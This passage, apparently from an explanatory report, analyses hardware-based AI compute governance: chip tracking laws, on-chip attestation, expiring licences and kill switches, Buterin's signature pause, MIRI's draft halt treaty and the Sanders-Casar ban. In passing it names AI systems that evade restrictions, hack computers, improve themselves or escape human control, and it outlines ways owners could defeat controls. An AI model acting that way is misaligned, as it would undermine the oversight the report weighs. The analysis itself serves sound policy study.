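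Commerce would see the register. The chip designer and whoever ran the trusted servers would probably see the location data. The June version would apply the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which limit public disclosure but allow officials to release information if they decide the national interest requires it.

Legal checks on the department are weak. The same 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, and the June version would extend this exemption to chip tracking. Officials could set stricter requirements for one company than for its rivals, add any country to the list of prohibited destinations, and waive the rules if they judged them too harmful to American competitiveness. Of these powers, only the waiver requires 30 days' notice to Congress with a detailed analysis. The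 claim about abuse is therefore plausible here, although the most likely victims are companies.

The Chip Security Act does not require surveillance of individuals to detect smuggled chips. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, and a server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply, without knowing who rents the machines. The argument that surveillance is necessary is stronger for remote rental, where data centres would have to sort customers by nationality, as under the cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

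### From exported chips to private ones

Congress would almost certainly have to change the law to track chips inside the United States. Every requirement in the June version depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so Congress would have to create a new duty for domestic sales or ownership, not just remove the clause about domestic chips. Covering gaming cards would take another change, because the bill directs the department to limit its list to data-centre products.

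Tracking data-centre chips inside the United States would require only modest technical changes. A chip can run the same software in Texas as in Malaysia, so the owner would mainly need to install it and someone would need to run servers nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. A chip company could also make tracking a condition of sale in the United States without any new law, as Nvidia has done for neoclouds abroad.

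Gaming cards in people's homes would be harder to track. Each card would need a secret key and firmware that could sign its replies to location checks, and cards already sold might lack one or both. Owners could also block the messages or disconnect the computer, and inspectors could not visit millions of homes as they can a data centre that stops responding. Extending the system to households would therefore probably require cards that stop working without regular contact with a server, a kind of control over a chip's functions that the bill does not mandate.

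Foster once wanted something closer to this for exported chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting up without a proper export licence. Instead of that restriction, the bill that Huizenga introduced that month included only a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and the July draft removed the study. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an August draft, still let officials consider improvements that served any national security or foreign policy objective they thought appropriate. The June 2026 version removed that phrase and added the clause about domestic chips. Legislators mostly narrowed the bill over about a year, which is evidence against the extension claim.

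The June version did expand one power. Designers, distributors and even people who guard the chips would have to supply information for the register, while the 2025 drafts required this only of licence holders. Some supporters already have a second use for the register in mind. Rehman wants it partly because it could later help verify an AI treaty, though that would still be oversight of large computing sites.

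Oversight is also spreading from the chips to the people and companies that rent them. In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) explains that overseas data centres now need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, far more than an individual would rent.

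Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much computing each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published these requirements. It has a commercial reason for them, since demand exceeds supply and it wants to know which data centres will use the chips soonest. But the lists also give Nvidia information about its customers' customers that the Chip Security Act would not require. If they include small accounts, Nvidia could learn the names of individuals who rent a single chip, and no statute limits how long it can keep those names.

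## Controls built into chips and the fear of remote shutdown

Besides location checks, researchers have proposed mechanisms that would report what an AI chip is doing, limit what it can do or switch it off. Most could work without identifying the chip's users, but some would give whoever holds a cryptographic key power over much of the world's computing.

### Reports signed by the chip

*Attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about its own identity, software or workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could work. Meters on the chip count events such as clock cycles, and a protected module signs the count with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody altered it.

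The simplest report would give only the number of operations, which is enough to check whether a training run crossed a legal threshold. A more detailed one would show whether the work was AI training or something else, such as a weather simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 mechanisms, cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work. The most detailed reports would cover the data a developer used or the safety tests it ran.

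Proving that something did not happen takes the most information. A company that wants to show it has trained no model above a threshold must account for all of its chips' computing time, since any gap could hide a training run. The regulator might see only the conclusion, but the system that produces it would have to record all of the chips' activity, including work unrelated to AI.

Much of the hardware exists already. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory and counters that track operations and power use. When it starts up, it also checks that its *firmware*, the low-level software that runs the chip, is signed. But its protected mode covers work on a single chip, and training a frontier model takes thousands.

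### Limits on linking chips together

Those thousands of chips also need very fast connections, so a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others is much less useful for frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to impose such a limit. With a *fixed set*, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod, where they communicate at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside. With an *adjustable cap*, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed.

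The fixed set is the hardest of these designs to abuse. It doesn't have to report anything, and a government cannot easily tighten it after the sale. Its inflexibility is a problem because chips in large clusters often fail, and operators need a secure way to replace them. An attacker might defeat it by modifying just a few chips to act as bridges between pods.

Better training methods may make both versions obsolete. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. If these methods become good enough to train frontier models, limits on connections would hamper scientific supercomputers and do little to stop AI training.

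### Licences that run out

Under *offline licensing*, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid digital licence. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory. Each licence works on only one chip, includes a number that prevents reuse, and allows a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much computing, it slows down or stops. In one design that Ansari describes, it drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

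An expiring licence is the most practical form of *remote disablement*, or kill switch. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a "stop" signal would be unreliable because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. With an expiring licence, the issuer disables the chip by declining to renew, without sending a signal. The chip does not need a constant internet connection, because owners can renew licences periodically online or by physical delivery (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

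Even if a chip reports nothing, the issuer of its licences could work out how heavily the owner uses it from how often the licences are renewed. Suppose each licence allows 10^21 operations. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, a busy H100 would use that up in about 39 days, and one that sat idle half the time would take about 78.

The circuitry could take up little of the chip. One design spreads 10,000 switches across it, each with about 40,000 transistors. The total is about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small switches leave enough room for defences against an owner who tries to extract secrets by measuring the chip's power use.

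Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the controls would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic because it would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes slowing AI workloads by degrees instead.

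### A second processor that checks the first

The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British government research agency, mainly so that rival states could check each other's AI work without revealing secrets. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that can read everything going in or out of the chip. If someone forced the enclosure open, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor would need a reliable clock to enforce rules with time limits.

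The firmware determines what the device reveals and permits. It might only confirm that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. It could also block large training runs or restrict a model to approved devices. Depending on the design, the chip's owner, one government or a group of states could set these rules. The device could stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months, which would keep the rules current.

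Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse". They prefer rules that apply to everyone over licences that target particular owners. They also suggest a "bill of rights" that would always permit some computing, such as work on small clusters, even after a licence expired. But nobody could reliably force owners to update this guarantee, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

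Two ideas from Petrie and colleagues would affect individuals. A developer might get around a size limit by splitting one large system into several models that look separate. To make this harder, they suggest requiring an authenticated connection between each human user and the model. They also imagine a future in which intelligence agencies use AI to catch "rogue actors" who stockpile consumer graphics cards. The basic design needs neither measure, but a system built for data centres could start to involve individuals in these ways once people tried to evade it.

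The maturity ratings in this table are Ansari's.

| Mechanism | What it reveals | Who holds the keys | Can the rules change after sale? | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Anything from a yes or no to details of the workload | Each chip has its own key, usually from the manufacturer | Yes, through firmware | Commercial versions exist; versions secure against hostile states need research |
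| Limits on linking | Little beyond which chips are connected | The manufacturer for a fixed set, a regulator for an adjustable cap | Hardly for a fixed set; easily for an adjustable cap | Speculative |
| Expiring licences | Which chip it is and roughly how much it is used | Whoever issues the licences | Yes, at each renewal | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Whatever the firmware allows | The owner, a government or several governments | Yes, by design | Needs research |

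### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. heise's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator, citing unnamed AI experts, accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking into the chip. The accusation followed the introduction of the Chip Security Act in Congress. The bill did not require a kill switch, but one of its cosponsors had planned a measure to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so the suspicion had some basis in American politics.

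Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The company argues that a kill switch would help hackers, because anyone who gained control of it could disable machines that hospitals and air-traffic controllers depend on. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

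Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, because the US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let it resume selling the H20 to China, and Chinese buyers would avoid a chip that Washington could turn off. That financial interest doesn't make the security argument wrong. Sastry and colleagues, who see some promise in remote enforcement, also warn that criminals or even an AI system outside human control could use such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

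Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that investigators with legal authority could still listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy. Investigators could decrypt the calls by obtaining both halves.

The chip never came into wide use. The public objected to the surveillance, and the technology had a serious flaw. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to recover the encryption key, and a receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a test. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that the test relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, and then make calls that the government could not decrypt.

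Chip controls most resemble the Clipper chip in how they concentrate risk. A stolen licensing key could affect every chip that depends on it, just as stolen Clipper keys would have exposed many people's calls. Blaze's discovery should also worry supporters of chip controls, because it showed that users could defeat the system, and owners of AI chips would have far more time and money to do the same.

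The comparison is weaker on privacy. The Clipper chip was designed to give the government access to private conversations, whereas a licence can limit a chip without revealing any data on it. Clipper was also meant for ordinary telephones, while most proposals for AI chips cover only data centres. But buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives to Nvidia, so market resistance would protect them less than it protected telephone buyers, who could reject Clipper.

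Nvidia distinguishes hardware kill switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user". But in November 2026 it said it would require overseas cloud companies to run its tracking software, so that software is no longer optional for them. An update to the H100's signed firmware could also add some controls without new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that this may be possible for several of the mechanisms they describe. Nvidia's statement that its chips contain no kill switch can therefore be true even though the chips have many of the parts needed to make one.

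### Safeguards proposed by the researchers

Sastry and colleagues want governments to exclude consumer hardware and use these controls only against harms too large to compensate for afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues would also exempt gaming cards. The exemption protects nearly everyone today, but it gives people who want to avoid the controls a reason to use gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for data centres. They add that chip companies might themselves want to detect this, because it breaches Nvidia's terms of service. Companies could therefore extend monitoring to gaming cards for commercial reasons, even if no government required it.

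Another safeguard is to disclose as little as possible. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor whose contents are meant to be hidden even from the computer's owner. Software inside it could examine a training run and release only the result of the check. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stayed below a size limit without disclosing its exact size.

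Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor the sealed environment is ready for this job. Ansari reports that the proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, and that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version of the sealed environment. Most existing protections also assume that the attacker is an outsider, but here the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory.

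Sastry and colleagues therefore want legal limits as well, preferably in statute. A law could restrict which controls a regulator may impose, what information it may request and which companies it may regulate. They also recommend public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, judicial review and public reports. They want regulators to reconsider their thresholds at least once a year, and to loosen controls that have become too strict as well as tighten weak ones.

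### When the government controls the signing key

Suppose a law allows each chip to report only whether it complied with a limit, and firmware enforces this restriction. Because the chip accepts any firmware with a valid signature, a later government that controls the signing key could issue a version that reports the full workload. If chips stop working unless they are updated every three months, owners would have to install that version within three months or lose the use of their machines.

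The guarantee processor makes this easier because it can already read everything that passes through the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that a FlexHEG used only to verify claims would give states no new coercive power. That is true while the firmware stays the same, but an update could let the device enforce rules. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) calls the key that signs compute licences "the locus of governance authority", a description that also fits the key that signs firmware.

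A company that holds the key offers some protection, because it can refuse to use it. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the higher courts never decided whether the government could force a company to sign. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also needed Anthropic's cooperation to take the company's models offline. An agency with its own licensing key could have let the licences on Anthropic's chips expire without the company's help.

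Engineers can make a safeguard harder to remove. They can build it into permanent circuitry, though nobody could then fix its mistakes. They can let owners refuse updates, which also lets violators refuse them. Publishing the firmware's source code would let outsiders notice a change, but it would not stop one. The most promising option is to require several parties to sign each update, which works only if they are independent of one another. The two agencies that held the Clipper keys were not, because both belonged to the federal government.

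### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts centralized power and cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what to avoid. But in *d/acc* (2025), he proposed a way to shut down most of the world's AI chips, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two so that society could prepare for a dangerous advance in AI. He would rather hold people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and would turn to hardware controls only if that were not enough.

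Each industrial AI chip would need three signatures a week to keep running, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not name any particular chip, so the same three would work for every chip in the world. To stop the bodies from secretly passing signatures to a favoured country, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

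Buterin's design leaves out an important feature of ordinary chip licences, the device number. O'Gara and colleagues include one in each licence so that nobody can use the licence on a second chip, but it also lets the issuer cut off one owner. Without the number, an official with a grudge against one company could use the signatures to stop its chips only by stopping everyone else's. The design therefore prevents the most direct kind of selective abuse, but it also means the three bodies could not use the signatures against a single reckless company.

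Any of the three bodies could still shut down the chips worldwide by refusing to sign. Sastry and colleagues warn that such schemes can give "enormous power" to everyone who holds a veto. One body could threaten a shutdown unless the others punished a particular country, although the threat would be hard to believe if its own members also depended on the chips.

Accidents are another problem. Suppose that each body has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week, because of a cyberattack or a political dispute:

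chance that all three sign = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

accidental shutdowns a year ≈ 52 × 0.03 ≈ 1.5

If any two signatures were enough, accidents would happen only about once every 65 years. But two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous AI system, and a government that wanted to keep its chips running during a pause would need to steal or coerce only two signatures. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, partly because nobody has worked out what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

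The signatures treat all chips alike only if nothing else can shut a chip down. Whoever controls the firmware updates could add a check for particular device numbers and use it to target selected chips. Buterin's promise of equal treatment therefore depends on keeping that part of the chip unchangeable, or on putting updates under the same shared control as the signatures.

Armies might order chips without the signature check. Buterin expects random inspections to help catch this, and thinks exemptions would be harder to arrange than under a shutdown that relied on law alone. Older chips are a bigger problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips without such controls will stay in use for a substantial period after new ones have them. A shutdown that applied equally to all new chips would still favour whoever had the most old chips, or a country that could make its own.

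Buterin was still arguing for the idea in December 2025. He responded to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres by saying that governments should build a "pause button" for emergencies rather than slow AI down now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*. He restricts it to industrial hardware to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and hopes that the nuisance of having to go online every week would deter governments from extending it. But he also expects that laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in about five years. A pause would therefore delay AI by only a few years, unless governments then put the same switch in laptops.

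## A worldwide cap on computing power

Buterin's pause would last a year or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants a halt that could last decades, so it can't put off the problem of laptops. Its researchers believe *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would plausibly cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

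*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed 35 measures that governments might need for a halt. A few months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty with specific limits. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.

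### The limits in the draft treaty

The treaty would begin with the United States and China and aim to include every other country.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
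| Keeping or linking more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took roughly four and five times as much compute, respectively, as the treaty would allow. The treaty would let people keep using such models, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to prevent it. Officials could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

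A developer in the middle band would have to show officials all of its training code and data. The data might include health or bank records, so the treaty would require supervised access, a log of who looked, and protection against copying. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons.

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. In an emergency, the staff's director could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

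Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Members could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules or had never joined. As a last resort, they could use sabotage or military strikes against those countries' data centres. A member that withdrew would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

These powers make the claim about abuse much more serious than it is for laws like SB 53. The mutual veto protects the United States and China from each other, but a company in Brazil or France would depend on both governments.

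### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip limit determines whether private owners have to deal with inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have exceeded it. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a little more than Sastry and colleagues assumed:

16 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second

10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

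10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Their figures are the better test of the rule because anyone trying to evade it would choose the faster format.

An owner of 16 chips could therefore reach the monitored band in a week or two with no inspector present. The owner would legally need approval first, but officials might never find out. Training a banned model from scratch on those chips would take at least two years, which is a much better deterrent.

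The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions, or in six months on the slower assumptions, and their owner could start from a downloaded model that had taken far more compute to train. At this scale, the treaty would rely on people obeying the law or on someone reporting those who broke it.

### When home computers catch up

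Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. Suppose that a home computer with a good gaming card does a fifth of the useful work of one H100. Running all year, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. The wait until it could train a model with a given ability in one year is then:

years = log(operations needed today ÷ operations available in a year) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

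An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today needs 400 times as much computing as the cap allows. If progress cuts that requirement threefold each year, the ability will come within the cap in about five and a half years (log 400 ÷ log 3).

The threefold estimate may now be too low. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, not the compute needed to train a model. But if training efficiency sped up by as much, it would improve ninefold a year (3 × 3), and every wait would be half as long.

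| Equipment, running for a year | Ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today | Ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, threefold progress | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 16 H100s, ninefold progress | 0.7 years | 2.8 years |
| One home computer, threefold progress | 5.5 years | 9.6 years |
| One home computer, ninefold progress | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |

The home-computer dates are probably too early, because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But they are also based on home computers getting no faster, and faster ones would make the dates earlier.

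Governments could keep lowering the cap to offset more efficient algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. After four years, it would be low enough to restrict a single gaming card, and the treaty would apply to ordinary households.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They would instead ban research that reduces the computing power needed for training. Barnett and colleagues are less definite. Their 35 measures include limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards, perhaps with compulsory monitoring of some hardware. They hope to exempt consumer computers unless dangerous models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing power.

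### Finding the chips

Most of the treaty's inspections would take place at chip factories and data centres. Countries would update their registers of large clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If one country suspected a hidden site in another, the council could send inspectors, and the suspected country would have to let them in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these visits a year.

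Large data centres are hard to hide. The chips alone in a centre with 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, which requires transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. But Ansari points out that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms, and that power use alone does not show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation. Inspectors would therefore still have to go inside to check what the chips are being used for.

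Once inside, inspectors could use cameras, measure network traffic and rerun some of a company's declared work. Ansari finds that the hardware tools most needed to verify a treaty are also the least developed, so people would do most of the checking at first. If inspectors could not check what chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Inspectors would not need a list of chatbot users, but rerunning a company's work could expose those users' data. Scher and colleagues want verification methods that hide this data from inspectors.

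Small clusters are much harder to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so satellites and electricity meters don't help much. Scher and colleagues rate compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and sting operations as the most useful methods for clusters of this size. In a sting, police might pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Governments could also examine sales records and interview the technicians who install equipment.

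Their timetable for registering clusters starts with those of 10,000 chips on the first day, then reaches clusters of 100 chips on day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. But the treaty gives countries just 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. To meet that deadline, a government would need to search far more aggressively than the timetable assumes.

The treaty wouldn't require owners to register single chips, but governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone was collecting them. Someone with 17 H100s at home would still own them but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet.

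### Supervising researchers

The treaty would restrict research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to train models across scattered computers. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Countries could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

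To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields. They could also track where those people worked and place auditors inside some organisations. An American scientist might have to answer questions from a Chinese official, perhaps with an American official present.

The number of people under supervision would depend on how broadly governments defined the fields related to AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Supervising the smaller groups would be comparable to security vetting, but supervising millions of people would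 be mass surveillance.

Barnett and colleagues also list tracking key researchers' locations and monitoring their computers. They believe governments could start tracking researchers with existing technology, whereas monitoring consumer computers has no working prototype yet. The most intrusive measures against researchers are therefore among the easiest to introduce.

The claim that enforcement requires surveillance is largely true for the research ban. A government can count chips without knowing who uses them, but it cannot tell whether someone is working on a forbidden training method without learning about that person's work. It could avoid some of this surveillance by concentrating on universities, publishers and funders. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want to stay within the law and keep their jobs. That would slow open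 research considerably but do much less to stop a small group working in secret.

The main precedent offered for a ban on AI research is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. Whether this rule is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and apply to methods that researchers have published openly for years.

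Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would require much less supervision of people. Rival countries could check the factories without inspecting how anyone used existing chips. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without research controls. That is doubtful, because if training efficiency tripled every year, existing chips would be about 59,000 times as effective for training after ten years. Progress might slow without new chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

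### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on less advanced systems. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

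According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI limit. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) adds that each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

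The pause and the charters would be developer-level rules that cover only a small number of models.

Another part of the bill could affect more people. According to Reason, it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can do both. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current AI, and objects to punishing what a system might do instead of harm it has caused.

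That objection is weak against the bill's main purpose, because a government cannot wait for the damage if it might be human extinction. The complaint about wording is stronger, because many traits "could lead to" superintelligence and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The word "possess" could also make the ban apply to individuals. The ban as Reason describes it depends on a system's traits, and the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so someone who keeps such a model on a home computer could be committing a crime. Prosecutors might never pursue that person, but a serious attempt to enforce the ban would create the same pressure to search homes as the hypothetical law against possessing a model's weights. An exemption for private copies, or a ban limited to developing and deploying models, would remove most of that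 pressure.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Such a law would apply mainly to a few companies' laboratories, but officials would need to inspect closely how those companies used AI in their own research.

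### Would a long halt need a police state?

Critics of an indefinite pause have long argued that it would lead to a world police state. As knowledge spreads and computers improve, more people could break the ban each year, and a single successful violation could defeat its purpose. Governments would then need the power to search anywhere, with no end date. Howard made a similar argument about licensing, but it applies better here because MIRI wants to prevent every violation.

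MIRI's proposals provide some of the evidence for this argument. The treaty would have no expiry date, and MIRI concedes that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers and the centralization of chips. As reassurance, MIRI cites the precedent that the US government "already conducts extensive surveillance (including against U.S. persons)". This also helps the critics, because existing surveillance may show that the treaty is feasible but gives little reason to trust officials with more.

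The supporters' best practical reply is that inspectors could account for nearly all new AI chips by watching the factories, without monitoring the public. The chips are scarce and come from very few companies, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. This argument works well for the first years of a halt, but it becomes less convincing as old chips become more useful, or if China builds a larger supply chain of its own.

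Supporters also point out that arms control did not require watching ordinary citizens. A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, and a 1991 treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The comparison is fair for data centres, but the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold every year, as the computing power needed for a given AI capability does. Governments also restricted what nuclear scientists could publish.

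The third reply is that extinction would end liberty as well. Scher and colleagues add that if a company did manage to control superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government has had. Their argument therefore applies whether or not the technology would obey its makers, but it depends on how likely superintelligence is and whether milder rules could prevent the same outcomes. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may accept interviews with thousands of researchers, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see only new powers for the American and Chinese governments.

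The treaty would also have to be more intrusive if governments waited. Limits on training are enough only while existing models cannot do the dangerous work themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. If METR and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are right about the models of 2026, that may have changed. A halt would then have to control how people use existing models, and inspectors would need to know what the chips in a data centre were being used for.

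## Right-to-compute laws and the critics' other alternatives

MIRI's draft treaty would let governments decide where anyone may keep more than 16 advanced chips. Montana took nearly the opposite approach on 16 April 2025, when its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Such laws limit regulators but do not address engineered pathogens or attacks on software. For those dangers, critics of AI safety policy mostly propose strengthening whatever an attacker would target.

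### What Montana's law protects

The Act treats owning and using "computational resources" as part of the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution. The term covers almost anything that processes or stores information, including phones, software and algorithms. Any state or local restriction on lawful computing that infringes those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The Act defines this as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include stopping fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres.

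MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this test as *strict scrutiny*, the toughest standard that American courts apply to a law. The government has to justify the law, and it usually fails. Courts in the other 49 states would probably require much less of the government. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, expects them to presume that legislators studied the issue before passing a law.

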